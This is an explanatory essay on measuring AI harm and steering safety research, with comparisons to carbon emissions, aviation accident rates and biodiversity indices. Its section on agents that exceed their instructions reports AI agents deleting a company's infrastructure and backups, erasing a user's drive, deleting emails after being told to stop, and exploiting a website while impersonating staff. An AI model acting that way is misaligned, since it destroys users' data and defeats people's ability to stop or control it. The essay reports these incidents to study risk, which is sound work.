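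The EU figure creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate models that used less computation. It can change the threshold too, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

### More capability from the same computation

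A tonne of CO2 emitted two years from now will warm the planet about as much as one emitted today, but 10²⁵ operations will probably produce a more capable model by then, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model and stay well under the EU threshold.

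Estimates of the rate vary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with its own total of about 3,360. The gains also depend on the size of the model, and for very small ones the study finds that progress could have been only 20-fold. Spread evenly over ten years, these figures imply:

| Gain over ten years | Gain per year | Operations needed in two years, instead of 10²⁵ |
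|---|---|---|
| 22,000 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3,360 times | 2.3 times | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 times (very small models) | 1.3 times | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |

An even spread is doubtful. The same study attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, the switch to the transformer network that today's language models use. If progress comes in jumps like this, a threshold could work well for years and then quickly become obsolete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures efficiency by looking for newer models that match older ones with less computation, but has too few suitable models to test whether the gains depend on size.

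One remedy is to convert operations into "effective compute", which counts each operation by how much it achieves compared with an operation in some base year. This is like converting methane into CO2-equivalent. But if efficiency triples each year, an operation in five years will count as 243 of today's, and if efficiency grows 2.3-fold each year, it will count as about 60. Scientists can measure in a laboratory how much heat methane traps, whereas the conversion rate for AI depends on future discoveries.

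The computation used to train the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, including some that are no longer remarkable. It also misses efficient models that would have been among the best when legislators set it.

Training totals also leave out the computation used to run a model. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for the 70-billion-parameter model. If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning about a problem instead of 1,000, it uses 100 times as much computation and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, but its training total stays at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

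### What a threshold is for

Even a perfect measure of computation would not show whether research made AI safer. According to figures from Ouyang and colleagues, training GPT-3 on human feedback took less than 2% as much computation as its original training, yet it greatly changed how the model behaved. A developer can use the same number of operations to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to answer them. By contrast, an energy analyst can subtract the tonnes of emissions that a wind farm avoids.

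Defenders of thresholds see them as a way to pick out models that might be risky, not as a measure of harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that they are the best available tool for this. Regulators would then examine those models more closely, using capability tests and other measures to supplement the threshold. This defence is reasonable because companies can estimate the computation before they start training, when no one can yet test the model, and a regulator who examines a harmless model wastes some time but can let it go. The weakness is that a dangerous model below the threshold may go unexamined. As efficiency improves, regulators will have to lower the threshold or find such models some other way.

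### Two records of AI incidents

Incident counts start with harm that has already occurred. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, after seeing how aviation and nuclear power learned from their failures. Volunteers and editors collect reports of harms and near harms, mostly from the news, and give each event a number. These numbers had reached at least 1828 by mid-November 2026.

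The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups articles about the same event and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD calls events that led to harm incidents and events that plausibly could lead to harm hazards. In early December 2026, its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined, over ten times as many entries as the other database.

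Some of the difference comes from what each collection counts. For example, the monitor recorded a hazard when Elon Musk warned in interviews that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Both collections also give very different events equal weight. The AI Incident Database counts one incident for a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without hurting anyone, and one for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million.

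The AI Incident Database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 and 148 from May to July 2026. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading such increases as trends in harm. While editing the database, he came across reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and decided to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, though harm there may not have risen in those months.

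### AI agents that exceed their instructions

Most entries in the database involve people misusing AI, especially for scams, or systems making mistakes. In early 2026, Atherton also noticed a cluster of incidents involving AI agents that could act on files and servers. A Claude Code agent reportedly deleted a company's infrastructure and database, including the backups. Google's Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache. Another agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it to stop.

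In late October 2026, the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating publicly available models when its agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to the database, they also impersonated staff. Epoch had neither approved nor been warned of at least one of the three events.

These cases are evidence that agents sometimes take harmful steps nobody authorised, both in controlled tests and outside them. That matters to the dispute over loss of control, where direct evidence is scarce. But they don't provide a failure rate, because nobody published how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble.

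Incidents are also hard to connect with particular research. Epoch's report does not name the models involved because Epoch had not independently verified them. The incident arose from a safety evaluation, so a simple count would treat it as a harm caused by safety research, although it may have taught the testers something that prevents worse incidents later.

### The missing denominator

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

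recorded incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that analysts should estimate these separately, as epidemiologists do for diseases. They tried this for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They started from an OpenAI figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They combined it with estimates of user numbers and with OpenAI's tests of how often its models gave undesirable responses, and assumed that other chatbots were similar:

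| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Total harm grew even though each conversation became less likely to go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues put the share of bad responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, so the monthly number of bad responses must have fallen steeply late in the year, which the yearly totals don't show. The drop from 20% to 8% came with an update to a single model, GPT-5. If the figures are right, the update prevented about 120,000 bad responses for every million such conversations.

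This comes unusually close to scoring safety work the way an analyst would score a wind farm. But it covers only one kind of harm and relies on OpenAI's tests of its own models. When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, they found only about a 59% probability that the risk per conversation was falling while use grew.

Incident records alone would have been almost useless for counting bad responses. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, compared with an estimated 2.4 million bad responses. The OECD monitor had 77 for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports. The counts are low because news outlets report deaths and lawsuits rather than ordinary bad advice.

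*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that journalists favour surprising or controversial events and that almost all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of harm to children, adds that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event to report. Companies know about many more failures than journalists do, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks fear of lawsuits deters companies from keeping records that a court could demand. The laws in the EU, California and New York require reports of only the most serious incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues note that none of these laws obliges authorities to publish the reports.

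In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) made a rough estimate of incidents per unit of use for all of frontier AI. They averaged several measures of incidents, including database entries, lawsuits and banned accounts, and several measures of use, including user numbers and company spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew to 3.8 times their starting level and use to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The decline persisted in 44 of 45 checks that left out one or two of the measures. However, the estimate is based on only three years of data, and a banned account may represent harm that a company prevented. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents.

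### Small incidents and rare catastrophes

Incidents per use could fall while the risk of catastrophe rises. Developers might prevent many small errors, and customers might then let the system control more important things because it seems reliable. Trout and colleagues themselves think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, citing invented refund policies in 2022 and lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

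For some disasters, such as earthquakes, small events help predict the frequency of large ones. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents a year with damage of at least $100,000, and the number falls steadily with size:

incidents per year with damage of at least *x* = 1,000 × ($100,000 ÷ *x*)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large incidents become rare:

| α | Incidents of at least $10 million | Incidents of at least $100 billion |
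|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 a year | One in 63 years |
| 1.0 | 10 a year | One in 1,000 years |
| 1.2 | 4 a year | One in 16,000 years |

With several years of good records, analysts could tell these cases apart by counting the $10 million incidents. They would still have to assume that the pattern holds for damage 10,000 times as great. That might be reasonable for fraud, where a large loss often consists of many small ones, but it is much less reasonable for loss of control, which could happen in a way unlike any chatbot error or fake video.

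### Accident rates in aviation

Airlines have a denominator that AI lacks, the number of flights. The International Air Transport Association counted 46 accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or 1.13 per million. Chance alone could easily put the annual count anywhere from the mid-30s to about 60, so analysts would probably notice within a year or two if the underlying rate halved. Only seven of the accidents were fatal, so analysts need many more years of data to see a trend in fatal accidents.

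The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* contrasts AI with aviation, where an accident means substantial damage or loss of life and an incident means a substantial increase in the risk of one. Airlines have to report accidents, and experts investigate them. Crews also report near misses confidentially. Healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised equivalents, according to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026). Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

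That rate covers everything that changed in aviation, from engines to pilot training. To score one line of research, analysts need to look at the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. For example, they can compare how often aircraft flew into mountains before and after airlines installed terrain warnings. AI companies could make a similar comparison for frequent failures, such as wrongly deleted files, if they recorded how many tasks their agents attempted. This method will not work for a catastrophe that has never happened.

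### Papers and spending

Funders can count the research itself. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that researchers published about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, around 2% of all AI papers. The count depends on which papers are labeled as safety research, and researchers disagree about which ones should be. Early work on human feedback adds to the count whether it made AI safer or more dangerous.

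Spending is no better as a measure of results. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for aligning superintelligence, and it dissolved the team the following year. Even if the team had used all of that computing power, the total would have measured only OpenAI's effort. In the National Research Council's study of energy research, the efficiency projects cost far less than the fossil energy projects but produced nearly three times the economic benefits.

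## Steering research when harm cannot be measured

The U.S. government funded solar research in the 1970s mainly because of the oil crises, and evaluators did not estimate the emissions this research had avoided until decades later. So a funder can favour a line of research without a score for it, provided it has some idea which way to steer. Economists have worked out how much more the funder needs to know.

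### A carbon tax and a research subsidy

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built the two-sector model that economists later extended to shale gas. In it, scientists choose between clean and dirty machines by comparing the profits they expect. If they are equally likely to succeed in either sector, the comparison has three parts:

profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = price effect × market size effect × productivity effect

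The price effect favours the less advanced sector, whose products are scarcer and therefore more expensive. The other two effects favour the more advanced sector, and they outweigh the price effect when clean and dirty products are substitutes, so fossil fuels keep their lead. Without intervention, scientists work only on dirty machines, and dirty production grows until the environment collapses.

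A subsidy for clean research can prevent this. From the model's equations, the smallest subsidy that moves every scientist to the clean sector is:

minimum subsidy = (1 + *g*)^(*k* − 1) × (dirty productivity ÷ clean productivity)^*k* − 1

Here *g* is how much a sector improves in one period if all the scientists work on it. The exponent *k* is larger when customers can switch more easily between clean and dirty products, and the formula holds when *k* is at least 1. Suppose that *g* is 10%, *k* is 2 and clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones. The subsidy must be more than 1.1 × 4 − 1 = 3.4, which means the government adds more than $3.40 to every dollar of profit from clean inventions. After eight periods, clean machines are far enough ahead that scientists keep working on them without the subsidy. If the government waits five periods to start, it has to add $10.40 per dollar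 and keep paying for thirteen periods.

Emissions do not appear in this formula. The government needs to know how productive the two sectors are and which one is clean, but not how much damage the dirty one does. The carbon tax is different:

tax per unit of dirty production = environmental damage per unit × present value of that damage

Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. The tax reduces pollution now, and the subsidy changes what people will be able to build later. A government that used only the tax would usually have to set it higher to also drive scientists out of dirty research, which would cut today's consumption more than necessary. To set the tax, the government has to measure the damage from emissions and put a price on it.

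Inventors respond to such incentives. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews ample evidence that higher energy prices change what people invent. In the United States, for example, new air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable, then became more efficient after oil prices jumped.

### What a label leaves out

A government that knows only which sector is clean can redirect research, but it can't be sure that this will prevent disaster. In the model, a temporary subsidy is enough only if the environment is still in good enough condition and clean products are close substitutes for dirty ones. If they are weak substitutes, the government has to intervene permanently, because dirty production keeps growing even after every scientist has left the dirty sector. Better clean machines make the whole economy richer, and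 people spend some of the new wealth on dirty products.

Much AI safety research isn't a substitute for capabilities research. A method that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests is useless without the chatbot. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model that fits this case better, in which scientists either make machines more productive or make the same machines pollute less. Subsidies for cleaner machines still prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent and they slow economic growth. If AI resembles this version, funders should not expect safety research to become self-supporting once it has caught up with capabilities research.

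The label also has to be right, and in AI it often may not be. Suppose each project a funder supports reduces risk by one unit if it really is safety research and increases risk by one unit if it isn't. The funder reduces risk overall if more than half of its labels are correct. If a mislabelled project does three times as much harm as a correctly labelled one does good, more than three-quarters of the labels must be correct. So a funder that relies on labels needs to know roughly how much harm its mistakes do, but it doesn't need to know exactly how much each project matters.

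### Taxing uncertain harm

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study a developer that chooses how far a new algorithm departs from existing ones. The further it departs, the less anyone knows about the harm it might do. They compare a tax on the harm regulators expect with a tax on the harm that occurs.

Suppose customers would pay $100 million for an algorithm that has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm to other people and otherwise does none. The expected harm is $200 million, so releasing the algorithm would be a mistake.

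| Policy | What the developer expects to pay | Does it release the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | Nothing | Yes |
| Tax on expected harm | $200 million | No |
| Tax on actual harm, paid in full | $200 million | No |
| Tax on actual harm, capped at revenue | $10 million | Yes |
| Tax on actual harm, paid in full, but the developer thinks the chance is 1% | $20 million | Yes |

If everyone agrees on the odds and the developer can pay for any harm, the two taxes work equally well. A tax on actual harm requires no forecast from the regulator, but it fails if the developer can't pay or underestimates the risk. A tax on expected harm still works in both cases, but the regulator has to estimate the 10% and the $2 billion beforehand, as SaferAI's analysts tried to do for ransomware.

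Guerreiro and colleagues consider both taxes impractical because the ideal tax would depend on the developer's private beliefs, and a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic. But in their formula for the tax on expected harm, the adjustment for these beliefs covers only the harm that the developer itself would suffer, which is one person's share among millions. The estimate of harm to everyone else matters far more in deciding whether to release an algorithm.

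They prefer to have regulators control testing and approval, as regulators already do for medicines. The developer first releases the algorithm to a small group, and the regulator decides what to do based on the results. In the example, if a trial would reveal for certain whether the algorithm is harmful, the regulator would approve it nine times out of ten, for an expected gain of $90 million. A ban gains nothing, and an immediate release to everyone loses $100 million on average.

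Rules of this kind matter most for moderately uncertain algorithms, which a developer would release without testing even though society would prefer to test them. A developer would test a very uncertain algorithm voluntarily, and nobody needs to test one that barely differs from its predecessor.

Testing can also justify taking more risk. In a numerical example, Guerreiro and colleagues give the algorithm only a 10% chance of being harmless. A developer acting alone chooses a novelty of 0.6 on the model's scale. A planner who cares about everyone chooses 0.16 if required to release the algorithm to the whole population at once, but 10.7 if able to test it first and withdraw it if it is harmful.

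Developers could still build algorithms riskier than the ideal one under this policy. A regulator could threaten to reject any such algorithm, but once a developer had built one and it had passed its trial, the regulator would have no reason to carry out the threat.

The policy also depends on trials that reveal the harm while it is still small. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if trials often reveal nothing unless many people take part, the developer may prefer either no release or a very large one. A few thousand users might be enough to show whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but not whether an AI system would take power if it could.

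### Learning about harm later

People have often discovered a technology's harm only after coming to depend on it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of Thomas Midgley, the chemist responsible for both leaded petrol and the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually moved industry to alternatives that were more expensive at the time. Switching was harder for nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run than ordinary-water ones, and probably safer, but the designers of nuclear submarines chose ordinary water. Companies then built on that experience, and the other designs fell behind.

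In Gans's model, scientists can advance either of two technologies, A and B. Each might prove harmful, and people find out by using them. Suppose people think a technology has a 40% chance of being harmful. If half the economy uses it without any sign of harm, their estimate falls to 25%. If the whole economy does, it falls to zero.

Gans finds that moving scientists away from a technology once it proves harmful can be a mistake. Suppose each research success adds 10 units of benefit, and a harmful technology does 15 units of damage however advanced it is. Technology A has had one success and has proved harmful, so it isn't worth using yet. Technology B has had no successes and has a 40% chance of being harmful. Another success would make A worth 20 − 15 = 5 units to society, while a first success would make B worth an expected 10 − (0.4 × 15) = 4 units. The government should therefore put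 more scientists on A. It should favour B only if B's chance of being harmful is below one-third.

This conflicts with a common argument for spreading research widely. Stirling (2014), for example, wants societies to explore diverse and uncertain paths instead of optimising a single one, and criticises narrow risk assessments that come too late to change much. Gans's result depends on the assumption that more research makes A more useful but not more harmful. If the damage grew with the benefit, as it might for an AI system that could also help criminals, a second success would not make A worthwhile.

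Gans then ranks four policies for a technology that has proved harmful. A ban on research is the worst, because firms keep using the existing version. A ban on use is better, a tax is at least as good as a ban on use, and liability for harm that occurs is at least as good as a tax.

Liability does well in this ranking partly because Gans assumes that a government can tax only observed harm, since it would struggle to justify taxing a suspicion. If A has proved harmful and B is only suspected of harm, firms that use B pay no tax, and too many adopt it. Under liability, firms take the risk into account because they might have to pay later. If a government could tax suspected harm accurately, a tax could do as well as liability or better in Gans's model. His disagreement with Guerreiro and colleagues, who rate liability lower, is therefore mostly about what regulators and developers can do in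 practice.

A limit on how much firms can pay weakens liability but doesn't change its place in the ranking. In the example, a firm that gains 10 units from B can pay for only 10 of the 15 units of damage. However, Gans assumes that a harmful technology is worth using once it has advanced far enough. If it did more than 20 units of damage, two successes would not make up for the harm, and he accepts that this would strengthen the case for bans. If researchers could detect harm in the laboratory, there would also be more reason to wait before using the technology.

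Liability is poorly suited to catastrophes. One that killed a tenth of the world's population would cause about 800 million deaths. Even at $1 million per death, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for only one eight-hundredth of the damage, and there might be no court left to order the payment. Liability works better for deleted files and bad advice, where the injured customer can sue and the company can pay. A government can choose between liability and a ban without a precise unit of harm, but it needs to judge whether anyone could pay for the worst outcome.

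### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies in AI

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) argues that funders can apply lessons from low-emission technology to AI and synthetic biology. It recommends delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies that reduce it. The paper considers one specific risk at a time, which avoids having to decide how much misuse is as bad as loss of control. Funders do need to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and be able to influence when it arrives, which Sandbrink et al. think is sometimes possible. The 2022 version of the paper described the approach as one way to find options, which policymakers should then examine more broadly.

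Filtering a model's training data is an example of a safety technology. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained language models without documents on dangerous biology. The models did worse on that subject but about as well on unrelated ones, and they were resistant to extensive attempts to retrain them. They could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The safety label seems right for the risk that criminals misuse a model they have downloaded, and a funder can see this without estimating the chance of an attack. The label doesn't imply that filtering also reduces the risk of losing control of AI.

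AI that finds and repairs flaws in software is a defensive technology, but attackers could also use it to find flaws to exploit. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the U.S. defence research agency, in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. Whether such systems reduce risk depends on who gets them first and how quickly companies install repairs. Analysts can measure how quickly companies install repairs, so a funder could use that to check the "defensive" label.

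The substitute is harder to judge. In 2025 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own and take no actions. It could replace AI agents in some research, but it would not provide the same service to a customer who wants an agent to book flights or write and run software. Somebody could also connect it to a program that acts on its predictions. In the 2012 model, a temporary subsidy works only when the clean product is a close substitute, so a funder who backed Scientist AI would have to ask how many users would give up their agents for it, as well as whether it is safe.

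Solar power is easier to label because it supplies the same electricity as coal and its emissions have been measured. For AI, a funder has to work out the label separately for each risk.

### Fossil fuels or aircraft

People who accept these labels can still disagree about whether safety researchers should work for companies that build AI. In an essay released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander imagines a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon works on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace works on fossil fuel safety. Everyone goes to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He points out that AI safety worked like this at the time, with two of the biggest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capabilities companies.

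Alexander also gives the companies' side, which is that building AI and making it safe might be complementary, like building aircraft and preventing them from crashing. Nobody expects an aircraft engineer to be hostile to Boeing. But many safety researchers believe that AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, and that the best hope is to delay AI until somebody does. If they are right, helping a company advance AI seems to work against their plan.

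Some AI harms resemble aircraft crashes, and others resemble pollution from coal. An airline loses customers and its reputation when an aircraft crashes, so it wants safe aircraft even without a regulator. Similarly, the developer of an AI agent that deletes its owner's files has a commercial reason to fix it. The damage from coal falls mostly on people who never bought the electricity. An AI system that helps a stranger make a weapon is closer to that case, because its other customers may still be satisfied. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify. It would hurt the developer too, but the developer would bear only a small part of the harm, and engineers can't learn from repeated failures as they can with aircraft.

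The fossil fuel comparison also fails when someone slows down alone. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, so if one country closes a coal plant, the total damage falls unless other countries burn more as a result. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises Alexander's first objection to slowing AI, which is that it would mainly slow the United States and let others win an arms race. If the others were more reckless, the world could be in more danger even though the total amount of AI research had fallen.

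Activists have slowed technologies before. Alexander says the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power effectively stopped an industry. Nuclear power is an awkward precedent because it has some of the lowest greenhouse gas emissions of any source of electricity. The OECD finds that governments have several times invoked precaution about energy technologies when political pressure and existing fears, rather than careful evaluation, arguably drove the decision. Analysts could later calculate how much replacing nuclear power with coal added to emissions, but if governments stopped the wrong line of AI research, they might never find out.

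### Biodiversity

Conservationists have no agreed unit for biodiversity, but governments still spend money and pass laws to protect it. In December 2022 nearly 200 countries adopted the Kunming-Montreal framework, which has 23 targets for 2030, including conserving 30% of the world's land and sea. They track progress with several measures, including extinction risk, the area of natural ecosystems, and the share of populations large enough to keep their genetic diversity.

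The measure for extinction is the Red List Index. Biologists score each species from 0, if it is in little danger, to 5, if it is extinct:

index = 1 − sum of scores ÷ (5 × number of species)

Suppose an island has ten bird species. Eight are safe and score 0, and two are critically endangered and score 4 each. The index is 1 − 8/50, or 0.84. If conservationists remove the rats that eat the birds' eggs, and both endangered species improve to a score of 2, the index rises to 0.92, even though the area of natural forest on the island may not change.

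Another well-known measure, the Living Planet Index, tracks the geometric mean of relative changes in vertebrate populations. If one species falls from 1,000 animals to 900 and another from 10 to 1, this mean falls by 70%, although the total number of animals falls by only 11%. The published index fell by 73% between 1970 and 2020, which many people misread as the loss of 73% of all wild animals. In 2020, Brian Leung and colleagues showed that the decline in the data they examined depended on fewer than 3% of the populations, and that the average rose when those were excluded. A government that relied on this index alone could badly misjudge where the problem was.

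Using several measures has drawbacks. A funder with $1 million can't calculate whether to remove the rats or protect 5,000 hectares of ordinary forest, because each project improves a different number. A government can also publicise whichever measure has improved. The world did not fully meet any of the 20 biodiversity targets it had set for 2020. The lack of a common unit may have made it easier to avoid blame, but it can't be the main reason the targets were missed, since CO2 has an excellent unit and emissions still rose for decades.

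Companies and investors would like one number to put in their accounts, and some scientists want one too. In 2020 Mark Rounsevell and colleagues proposed a single headline biodiversity target of fewer than 20 known extinctions a year, which they hoped would focus attention as the 2°C limit had done for the climate. Andy Purvis, a biodiversity researcher at London's Natural History Museum, argued against any single overriding target. Common species can become much rarer, and whole ecosystems can shrink, long before anything goes extinct.

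England has tried a common unit on a small scale. Since 2024 most large building projects have had to increase biodiversity by 10%, which developers calculate from habitats:

biodiversity units = hectares × distinctiveness × condition × importance of the location

A hectare of grassland with a distinctiveness of 4 and a condition of 2 is worth 8 units in an ordinary location, so a developer who builds on it must provide 8.8 units. Half a hectare of habitat with a distinctiveness of 6 and a condition of 3 is worth 9 units, before deductions for delay and the risk of failure. Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues found that developers' plans in councils that adopted such rules early would reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34%, usually in return for promises of smaller but better habitats years later. The unit makes it possible to set a legal requirement and check the arithmetic, but it also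 lets developers replace existing fields with habitats that may never reach the promised condition.

AI funders could use separate measures in the same way. They could set one target for resistance to jailbreaks, another for harmful incidents per million uses and a third for how quickly companies repair software flaws, without deciding how many jailbreaks equal one incident. They would have much less to report on loss of control, because AI researchers have no agreed measure of how close it is that compares to ecologists' counts of the birds left on an island before a species dies out.
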